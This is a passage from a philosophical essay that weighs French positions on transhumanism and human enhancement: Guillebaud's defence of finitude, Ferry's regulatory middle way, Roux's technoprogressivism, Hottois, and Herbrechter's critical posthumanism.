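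His alternative is *invention normative*, the making of new norms. He defines ethics as reflection on the ranking of values that humanity accepts at a given moment. These values always conflict and their content changes, although nobody can live without treating some as absolute. In his foreword to Rey's *L'avenir du transhumanisme* (2019), he still maintained that ethics must not only prohibit but also explore new ways of being.

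Some of his conclusions were permissive. Fridrichová reports that he saw nothing immoral in cloning a sterile member of a couple, and that he would accept some eugenics if it removed traits such as aggression. But he did not expect a superhumanity, and he did not trust laboratories and companies to bring about progress by themselves. He criticised scientists for premature announcements about gene therapy and AIDS, and companies for trying to impose modified crops on Europe without explanation.

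On risk, Lecourt followed Gaston Berger, the French founder of *prospective*, the study of possible futures. Berger regarded it as an ethic more than a science. Since some events can't be predicted, he thought people should prepare to meet dangers and seize opportunities. Lecourt added that nobody can prove the absence of risk, so demanding certainty would stop all progress. He thought someone who suspects a danger should investigate it and look for a way around it.

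Fridrichová complains that Lecourt tells his readers to change their values without telling them how. A further difficulty is how to know that a new norm is better than the one it replaces. Near the end of the book, Lecourt answers that the task of ethics is to organise our emotions and thoughts so that our abilities to think, act and feel grow, for ourselves and for others. This standard is attractive, but it defines what is most worth having in a human life, which is much of what people wanted from the idea of human nature. Much depends on it in Lecourt's own example of editing aggression out of a child, which might enlarge the child's capacity to feel or reduce it.

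### Guillebaud and the alarmed camp

Guillebaud's use of "techno-prophet" does not show that he took the term from Lecourt. In 2017 he introduced it as a name people had got into the habit of using and credited nobody, and the abridged extracts of 2011 explain it without mentioning Lecourt. Lecourt may have had *Le Principe d'humanité*, published two years earlier, in mind when he described the bio-catastrophists, but this is not established. Lecourt's description is still a useful test of Guillebaud's argument.

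Guillebaud and Lecourt agreed about the techno-prophets. Guillebaud (2011) calls transhumanism an eschatology, a doctrine of the final ends of man and the world, which is close to Lecourt's diagnosis. Both also distrusted the stock character of the mad scientist. Lecourt blamed Hollywood for its murderous biologists and doctors, and Guillebaud devoted a chapter of *La Vie vivante* to the mad scientist as a "misleading figure". By 2017 Guillebaud had become less careful. He raised the idea of mad scientists as a question in the title of his article, but then wrote of "the madness of these so-called scientists" as a fact.

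The 2017 article resembles what Lecourt attacked in other ways too. Guillebaud speaks of a crime and a new totalitarianism, and he treats finitude as something nobody may revise. He also relies on Jonas, but Lecourt objected to Jonas's ethics of fear, while Guillebaud borrows his argument about birth and newcomers. That argument does not depend on predicting disaster. It would apply even if a world without death arrived peacefully and worked as promised, because it concerns whether such a success would be worth having. Lecourt's charge that catastrophists secretly worship the power of science does not answer it. Nor could Lecourt easily embarrass Guillebaud by pointing out the religious element in his argument, since Guillebaud introduced it himself.

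### Ferry's two transhumanisms

Ferry, who was minister of education from 2002 to 2004, looked for a position between the camps and turned it into a political programme. He opens *La Révolution transhumaniste* (2016) with the Chinese geneticists who, in April 2015, reported an attempt to edit the genomes of human embryos. Ferry says they used 83 embryos and that, because of Chinese secrecy, no one is sure whether the embryos were viable or what came of the experiment. The researchers had answered both questions in a published paper. They used 86 embryos, chosen because they could not develop into babies, and most of the edits failed. Ferry was right that the technique was no longer science fiction, but he made the episode sound more sinister than it was.

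His main distinction is between improving human biology and merging humans with machines. Supporters of biological enhancement want to correct genes, slow ageing and add healthy years of life. The people enhanced remain living human beings, and Ferry places this programme in the humanist tradition of Condorcet, a lineage Besnier rejects. The other project, which Ferry associates with Kurzweil, aims at hybrids of human and machine and at minds that no longer need a living body. Ferry thinks it rests on a crude materialism. He argues that a machine may imitate intelligent behaviour, but that this does not give it self-awareness or emotions.

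The distinction separates two different hopes that Guillebaud tends to treat as one. It works less well as a rule for medicine, because a cochlear implant already connects a machine to the nervous system and hardly anyone thinks its wearer less human. Ferry's real aim seems to be to rule out replacing the living person, and a device inside the body need not bring that any closer.

He accepts correcting serious genetic disease, including in embryos if the technique becomes safe, and welcomes a much longer healthy life. He rejects the posthuman project of hybrids and uploaded minds. He is less definite about enhancements in between, such as greater strength, height or intelligence, which would raise the hardest questions for legislators.

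The book's subtitle links "technomedicine" to the "uberisation" of the world, and Ferry devotes a long chapter to companies such as Uber and Airbnb. He thinks the platforms and the new medicine both depend on digital networks, connected objects and the analysis of huge quantities of data. He also sees a similar liberal impulse in both, since transhumanists want to free individuals from what nature gave them and platforms let people bypass established professions. The American essayist Jeremy Rifkin had predicted that the sharing economy would push capitalism aside. Ferry replied that the platforms extend the market because they turn a private car or a spare room into merchandise. The comparison explains why Ferry worries about laws that are passed only after a business has already changed how people live, though it is little help in deciding whether anyone should edit an embryo.

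### Fukuyama, Sandel and Habermas

Ferry tests his position against three critics who would restrict enhancement much more severely. Fukuyama, in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), argues from human nature. As Bourgois explains, Fukuyama thinks human nature, with its good and bad traits, led most societies towards liberal democracy and the market. Drugs, longer lives and above all genetic engineering might change human nature, and the political order with it.

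Ferry answers that nature is no guide to morality, since disease and selfishness are both natural. In the tradition of Rousseau and Kant, to which he belongs, human dignity lies in the freedom to depart from nature. This refutes the idea that human nature is sacred, but not Fukuyama's prediction that people may stop respecting equal rights once their abilities differ too much. Someone who thinks nature has no moral authority could still fear that outcome.

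The American philosopher Michael Sandel, in *The Case against Perfection* (2007), argues that talents and children are gifts we should learn to accept. He says that parents who design a child lose their openness to what they did not choose, and that the fortunate feel less solidarity with others once they believe they owe their talents to good planning. Ferry regards this as a religious argument that cannot bind unbelievers. A Catholic essay, *L'homme du futur* (2019), complains about this kind of response, saying that anyone who asks people to receive the human condition as a gift will be told that the request falls outside the secular framework. Ferry's answer is too quick, because Sandel says that a person can be grateful for an unearned talent without believing that God gave it, and his point about solidarity concerns how the fortunate treat the unlucky.

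Habermas, in *The Future of Human Nature* (2001), begins with the child's freedom. Adults can criticise the upbringing their parents gave them and partly undo it, but they cannot do the same with genes their parents chose. A person whose parents chose his traits may find it hard to think of himself as the sole author of his life. Ferry replies that nobody chooses his own genes, and that leaving them to chance does not make a child freer. He adds that better health or a longer life would give the child more options.

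That argument is convincing for health, where Habermas himself would allow treatment to prevent grave illness because we can presume the child's consent. It is less convincing when parents select a talent to produce a violinist. They have a plan for the child and may be disappointed if he gives up music, whereas a talent that arises by chance is not part of anyone's plan.

### Regulation

Ferry proposes regulation. He describes the conflict as tragic in the Greek sense, because each side defends something legitimate, and he rejects both a general ban and laissez-faire. He wants public authorities to decide which uses to permit and under what conditions. He admits that this will be difficult, because research advances faster than parliaments can legislate, few politicians understand it, and patients refused in one country can travel to another. A national law may therefore do little, so he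 wants regulation at least at the European level.

In 2025 Ferry published *IA : grand remplacement ou complémentarité ?*. The title refers to the question of whether artificial intelligence will replace people or complement them. This differs from his concern in 2016, which was what human beings should be allowed to become, because a machine could take over much human work without anyone being enhanced.

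### What humanism protects

Lecourt and Ferry think humanism protects people's power to change the human condition. Lecourt ended his Marseille lecture by asking people to show that man "is always capable of reinventing his way of being human", but Ferry opposes using this power to replace humans with machines. Guillebaud thinks humanism protects the human condition itself because, in his view, finitude makes people what they are.

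All of them can appeal to old authorities. Giovanni Pico della Mirandola, the Italian Renaissance philosopher, proclaimed that man may be whatever he chooses to be. Guillebaud complains that Kurzweil takes this literally. The complaint is fair, because Pico meant a moral and spiritual ascent that God had given man the freedom to attempt. Still, the wish to remake man is also part of humanism. In *Humanisme post et trans*, the cultural theorist Herbrechter (2025) even calls the "new man" the foundation of all humanism. He writes from critical posthumanism, an academic current that questions the humanist idea of "man" and also rejects transhumanism. If he is right, Guillebaud was defending one side of the humanist tradition against another.

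Guillebaud's best reply is that a regulator who permits one enhancement and forbids another must have some idea of what a human being could lose, and a decision-making procedure does not supply that idea. In *Le transhumanisme en question(s)*, the philosopher Mazauric says that everyone counts a heart transplant as progress, but asks whether the same is true of choosing a child's eye colour or injecting collagen into the heels to wear high shoes comfortably. She asks by what criteria anyone can separate true progress from false, and notes that the line between treatment and improvement is often unclear.

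Ferry could answer that his standard is freedom, so a measure is acceptable if it leaves people able to direct their own lives, and he needs no list of natural traits to judge this. But this standard is also an account of what matters most in a human being, and Ferry brings it to regulation rather than deriving it from regulation. The same is true of Lecourt's appeal to people's growing abilities to think, act and feel. Guillebaud could therefore say that both rely on a principle of humanity while criticising others for having one.

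Guillebaud's own principle, however, would be of little help to a regulator. A gene edit that lowered cholesterol in healthy people would not turn anyone into an animal, a machine or a thing. He defended finitude more firmly than any other part of the human condition, but finitude rules out only immortality. Someone who lived to 150 would still die and would know that death was coming, so Guillebaud would need another argument to forbid the longer life that Ferry welcomes.

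## French transhumanists and the charge of bioconservatism

Nearly all the transhumanists in Guillebaud's writings are American. The organised French movement was milder, and by 2017 its best-known spokesman had accepted several of the objections Guillebaud was making.

### The Association française transhumaniste

Marc Roux, a historian by training, co-founded the Association française transhumaniste, also known as Technoprog, in the late 2000s. According to IRCAM's short biography *Marc Roux*, he has spoken at the National Assembly and before the national ethics committee. He wrote *Technoprog* (2016) with Didier Coeurnelle, a Green councillor in the Brussels district of Molenbeek. Both are technoprogressives, transhumanists who want enhancement to be publicly regulated and open to all. They have critics on the left, including the anti-technology activists of Pièces et main d'œuvre, whose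 *Ecologisme et transhumanisme* accuses them of bringing the transhumanist wolf into the green sheepfold.

In *Entre le désir d’améliorer l’homme et la peur de le perdre*, a talk for a Protestant parish in Paris, Roux (2017) complained that French critics were attacking a movement that had largely changed. It began around 1980 among Californian libertarians who gave little thought to health risks, the environment or social justice. French critics discovered it in the early 2000s, when many of its activists had moved left. Internal surveys of the world association, which had about 2,000 members, found more than 40% technoprogressives and about 20% libertarians. Roux also blamed translation. American transhumanists use "posthuman" for a greatly enhanced human being, while French critics take it to mean someone who comes after humanity and must therefore be inhuman.

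Guillebaud is open to this complaint because he took his most vivid quotation from Les Mutants. Roux says that this group was about ten anonymous contributors to a website, active from 2002 to 2008, so it had been inactive for three years when Guillebaud presented its creed as Kurzweil's. Les Mutants had demanded "imprecaution", but Roux's association took the opposite position on risk. Roux accepts a reasonable precautionary principle and wants companies to test new products far more thoroughly than they did at the time.

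Roux also gives up most of the promises that Guillebaud attacks. He regards absolute immortality as a religious idea that a materialist should reject. He reasons that a mind needs finite material support and that a finite thing can never take in the whole of reality, so nobody could be certain of not dying. He is sceptical about freezing the dead, and he thinks an uploaded mind might be a different person from the original. He dismisses the singularity as a "spiritual eschatology", which is almost Guillebaud's verdict on transhumanism.

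Roux keeps the hope of a healthy life that medicine continually prolongs. With more time, people could retrain and start again several times, instead of having only one chance to succeed between school and retirement. He would also like people to be free to acquire new senses and to escape the physical and mental inequalities they were born with.

His most ambitious hope is to change behaviour. He argues that human brains evolved for palaeolithic conditions, leaving people too aggressive and not empathetic enough for modern life, and that neuroscience might one day let them change this. He insists that education, law and political action must continue, but ends by suggesting that without moral enhancement all our cultural, moral and religious efforts may be in vain, and every revolution may only repeat the last. Guillebaud's charge that transhumanists replace politics with technology fits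 this passage better than it fits most of the texts he quoted.

Dorthe (2019), in *Malédiction des objets absents*, studied the association from the inside and described its members as hesitant activists who worked hard to appear rational and respectable. He also found that transhumanists seldom showed much interest in the ecological crisis, although Roux says his association puts environmental questions back at the centre of transhumanism. The association was small, with more than a hundred members and about a thousand sympathisers in 2017 by Roux's count, and Roux conceded that Google and the other technology giants were the ones producing transhumanism in practice. That concession supports Guillebaud's account of who has the power, though Roux can fairly object to his portrait of transhumanists.

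The association has since taken up a subject that would have troubled Guillebaud more than longevity. After June 2025, AFT Technoprog announced a debate, *Café-Débat : L’être humain face aux nouvelles formes de conscience*, with Augustin Frey-Trapp, a lycée pupil who had published a manifesto for equality between humans and artificial intelligence. Frey-Trapp demands the same equality for all conscious beings, including any extraterrestrials. The association does not necessarily share his views, but his proposal removes the boundary between man and machine far more directly than a longer life would.

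### Laurent Alexandre

Roux counts Laurent Alexandre, Besnier's debating partner, among the convinced transhumanists who avoid the word because it has a bad name. Alexandre still makes transhumanist promises in his books. He published *La Mort de la mort* ("the death of death") in 2011, a title Roux considers merely an effective slogan, and returned to the theme in 2024 with *ChatGPT va nous rendre immortels*.

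Unlike Roux, whose main concern is how to share enhancement, Alexandre is mainly concerned with how people can keep up with machines. In *La Guerre des intelligences* (2017), he predicted that competition with machines would push people to raise their own intelligence through embryo selection or brain implants. In 2025 he and the economist Olivier Babeau published *Ne faites plus d'études* ("stop studying"), on how people should learn now that artificial intelligence is changing the value of a degree. He has little patience with doubters. Rey recalls that at a Paris technology fair in 2017 Alexandre dismissed pessimists as old gentlemen who could no longer get an erection.

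Yet in a 2018 debate with the biologist Jacques Testart, Laurent Alexandre said that science "creates just as many problems as it solves", a view close to Ellul's, but that he did not think anyone could stop it. The debate appeared in *La Vie*, the weekly that published Guillebaud's column, and Genethique's *Jacques Testart vs Laurent Alexandre* gives the exchange in English.

If Alexandre is right about competition, it is hard to see how enhancement could remain voluntary. Even if nobody forced them, parents who would prefer not to select an embryo might do so for fear that their child would fall behind. This is a serious problem for Roux, whose programme assumes that a democratic society can decide which enhancements it wants and then offer them to everyone.

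### Hottois and the humanist case

Gilbert Hottois, the Belgian philosopher whom Rognon counts among Ellul's heirs, gave the movement a more careful defence. In *Visages du trans/posthumanisme a la lumiere de la question de l’humanisme* (2015), he defines transhumanism as encouraging people to use technology voluntarily to enhance their physical, cognitive and emotional capacities, without any final limit. He traces it to Julian Huxley's "evolutionary humanism". Huxley wrote of "man remaining man, but transcending himself", and expected this to happen mainly through education and the growth of the mind.

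The link to Huxley is real, but it helps present-day transhumanists less than it seems to. As Hottois points out, Huxley hardly mentions technology, because almost none existed that could alter the human body. His version sounds humanist because it relies on schooling and self-cultivation, which later transhumanists have largely replaced with technology. Huxley also imagined a new existence as different from ours as ours is from that of Peking man, which is hard to reconcile with the promise that man would remain man.

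Hottois also separates Huxley from Teilhard. Teilhard thought that technology would help to unite humanity, but that God would have to complete the ascent, which would then leave both science and matter behind. Few transhumanists share this last belief, so Teilhard's work is weaker evidence against Guillebaud than it first appears.

In an earlier lecture, *Humanisme, transhumanisme, posthumanisme*, Hottois (2013) examined the humanism of official Europe. A 2004 report for the European Commission had accepted engineering "for" the mind and body but rejected engineering "of" them. Hottois thought the report relied on a partly obsolete picture of man, which took account of history but hardly of evolution, and so allowed for improvement only through better surroundings, schools and institutions. He believed that transhumanism, properly understood, was a progressive humanism that could incorporate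 scientific discoveries. But he called its evolutionary outlook "dangerous", because applying it brutally could produce a barbaric posthuman world.

Guillebaud does not quite fit this picture of an out-of-date humanist, because he had read the ethologists and accepted much of what they found. Hottois's complaint about *Beyond Therapy*, a 2003 report by President George W. Bush's bioethics council, fits him better. Hottois objected that *Beyond Therapy* celebrated finitude, from the genetic lottery at birth to old age and death, and praised people for enduring what medicine might spare them. Guillebaud also celebrates finitude, though he does not praise suffering.

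### Who is a bioconservative?

It is not clear who coined "bioconservative". The word spread in English-language bioethics in the early 2000s, mainly among people who favoured enhancement. James Hughes, who led the World Transhumanist Association, also used the ruder "bioluddites", after the English textile workers who smashed machines. Crozatier (2014), in *Transhumanisme et héritage prométhéen*, quotes his 2004 appeal for transhumanists to meet the "bioluddites" on equal terms in public debate. In 2012, Alexandre published an article in French, "Transhumanisme versus bioconservateurs". Bourgois quotes his claim that transhumanists had already won "the battle of expertise and influence" in the war over modifying man.

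Bourgois uses the word as an ordinary academic category. His examples are the American bioethicist Leon Kass, who chaired Bush's council, the environmental writer Bill McKibben, and Fukuyama, Sandel and Habermas. He says they generally defend an unchanging human nature. This is true of Fukuyama, but Habermas argues from the freedom of the child and Sandel from gratitude for unchosen gifts. The label groups people by what they oppose and implies that they all oppose it for the same reason.

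In Hottois's sharper definition, which Bourgois also quotes, bioconservatives base their prohibitions on two certainties: that any transhuman or posthuman alteration degrades the person who undergoes it, and that superior beings would treat ordinary humans as inferior. Hottois counts Jonas among them, and Guillebaud took his argument about birth from Jonas.

Nobody appears to have called Guillebaud himself a bioconservative, and he is not on Bourgois's list or in Hottois's definition. The charge is against a class of critics, and whether he is one of them depends on his views on human nature, enhancement that harms nobody, and the law.

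The evidence about Guillebaud's view of human nature is mixed. The finitude he defends is as fixed and binding as anything in Fukuyama. But he also asked for an act of faith in the principle of humanity, which would be unnecessary if he thought nature had settled what it means to be human. He seems to think that people must keep choosing to uphold a definition of man, and that mortality is the one part of it they may not revise.

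Guillebaud never discusses an enhancement that is safe, voluntary and available to all. Some passages suggest that he would reject one. He describes the whole project as renouncing the human condition, and he thought that enhanced people would make everyone else subhuman by contrast. But in 2001 he saw great promise in genetics, and his usual complaints concern profit, lobbies and inequality, which a treatment available to all might avoid. He would probably have opposed immortality and mind uploading on any terms, but seems not to have worked out what he thought about other enhancements.

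Guillebaud wanted laws and limits on biotechnology rather than leaving it to individuals. But limits on genetics are a weaker demand than a general ban on enhancement, and Ferry calls for them too. Guillebaud shares some of the bioconservatives' reasons, but it isn't clear that he shares their prohibitions. Anyone who calls him a bioconservative should say whether they mean the reasons or the prohibitions.

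### Twenty more years

Suppose researchers develop a safe treatment that adds twenty healthy years to life, and the state offers it free to everyone who wants it. Roux would approve. Guillebaud's arguments do not all apply to it in the same way.

The charge of contempt for the body is the weakest here. Someone who asks for twenty more years of walking, eating and embracing grandchildren is hardly trying to escape the body. Guillebaud, who criticised the promise of perfect health, could still object if the treatment taught people to see their bodies as machines that always need servicing. But that objection is to an attitude that only some patients would have.

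His claim that mortality defines us does not apply, because the patients would still be mortal and know it. Life expectancy in France rose from about 45 to about 79 during the twentieth century, partly because far fewer children died, and nobody thinks the French became less human as a result.

Jonas's argument about newcomers still applies, but in a weaker form. In a stable population with no migration, the number of births per person each year equals one divided by life expectancy. At a life expectancy of 83 years, roughly the French figure, there are about 12 births a year for every 1,000 people. At 103 years there would be just under 10, a fall of about a fifth. There would be fewer young people and fewer surprises, but still plenty of both. At 1,000 years there would be one birth a year for every 1,000 people, and births would stop altogether only if nobody died.

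So Jonas identified a real drawback that grows with each extension of life, but there is no particular age at which it becomes intolerable. Roux does not want to stop at twenty years. He hopes medicine will continually prolong life, so he would have to say how few newcomers he is prepared to accept. A defender of Guillebaud would have to explain why twenty years are too many when the twentieth century's gains were not.

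The fear of two humanities depends on what "free to everyone" means. A treatment that is free in France may be unavailable in Mali, and even in France the first patients would get it years before the last. Guillebaud expected this delay. Some people would also refuse the treatment, perhaps for religious reasons, and insurers or employers might lose patience with them. These are serious policy problems, but any new medicine raises similar ones, and none requires a government to withhold the treatment.

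A version of the two-tier society also already exists. The French statistics office reported in 2018 that the richest 5% of men could expect to live about thirteen years longer than the poorest 5%. If everyone gained twenty years, the treatment would leave this gap unchanged. Guillebaud wanted people to struggle over wages and schooling instead of waiting for a device, and the example supports him on this point. But he could hardly use it to justify denying the poor those twenty years.

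### The comparison with Nazism

Roux accepts that the risk of inequality is real. He says that every unequal society has first put new technology at the service of the powerful, and that this is a reason to change the politics rather than reject the technology. This is a better answer than Rey allows when he writes that the social question does not exist for transhumanists, but it is incomplete. Roux invited transhumanist thinkers to a conference in Paris in 2014 to say what they would do about inequality, but his talk offers no way to pay for equal access or impose it on the companies that he says control the field. He also warns his listeners not to confuse transhumanism with politics, although equal access depends on politics.

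If he solved these problems, equal access would address most of what Guillebaud feared in 2011, when he expected a minority to buy its way ahead of everyone else. It would not fully address the version of this fear that Guillebaud took from Legendre in 2017, in which the unenhanced become subhuman simply because enhanced people exist. Someone who refused a free enhancement would still rank below those who accepted it.

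But this version of the argument would apply equally to literacy and vaccination, which have not turned the people without them into *Untermenschen*. The Nazis began with a doctrine of race and of lives not worth living, rather than with an observed difference in ability, and they used the state to enforce that doctrine, sterilising some 400,000 people and murdering many others. A difference between groups becomes that kind of hierarchy only when people deny the disadvantaged group equal rights. Guillebaud says that the superman will be able to dominate ordinary people, but he does not explain how the enhanced would come to deny them equal rights. Besnier's point that transhumanists distrust the state also weakens the comparison with Nazism.

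The worry still has some merit, which is easier to see without the reference to Hitler. Hottois cites a warning from a European research project that if the promotion of abilities has no upper limit, normally able people become "always already disabled". The British cyberneticist Kevin Warwick, a prominent advocate of enhancement, called people who refuse it "chimpanzees of the future", the phrase that appears in Besnier's account of Alexandre. Roux's wish to free people from natural inequalities is kinder, but it too treats ordinary variation as a deficiency to correct. Equal access cannot remove this attitude and might strengthen it, because people who declined free help would get less sympathy than people who could not afford it. Guillebaud identified a danger of contempt, but he weakened his case by describing it as a danger of totalitarianism.

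### Herbrechter's double refusal

So far the argument has been between people who want to defend the human being and people who want to improve it. Herbrechter rejects both positions on behalf of critical posthumanism. He distances himself from transhumanist "bioperfection" and from a "bioconservatism" that appeals to nature, and he is equally sceptical of new humanists who defend human exceptionalism. He thinks humanists have always defined man by excluding animals and machines, and that this is no longer tenable because nature and culture, or humans and their technology, are too entangled to separate.

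Herbrechter's political case, made in *Vers la déconstruction du transhumanisme* (2025), is more urgent. He says that transhumanism is now in power in the United States, allied with neoliberal economics and far-right populism. He argues that simply reviving humanism cannot resist it, because humanists share the ideal of perfecting man, and because their universalism did not prevent slavery, colonialism or the genocides of the twentieth century.

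Herbrechter's account of power has dated quickly. Elon Musk left his government post at the end of May 2025, and Mark Zuckerberg and Jeff Bezos, whom Herbrechter also places in the government, never held office. The historical charge is too broad. Las Casas appealed to a common humanity to condemn what the colonists were doing, and violating a principle does not refute it. Herbrechter is more persuasive about the shared ideal, since Roux and Hottois both present transhumanism as an extension of humanism.

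Like Guillebaud, Herbrechter calls transhumanists late heirs of the gnostics, for whom the death of the animal body is the ultimate scandal. But he would reject Guillebaud's five boundaries, and he wants to extend the idea of a subject to animals, plants and even technical objects. His view of machines is therefore closer to that of the young speaker at the transhumanists' café than to Guillebaud's.

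Guillebaud's question, who holds human rights if there is no human subject, is still worth putting to Herbrechter. Herbrechter replies in effect that he is dismantling humanism, not the human being, and insists that humans keep a "particular responsibility" for all the others. But nobody holds a plant or a machine responsible for the future of the planet. If only humans can carry that responsibility, they are exceptional in at least one respect, and Herbrechter needs some version of the boundary he wants to remove.
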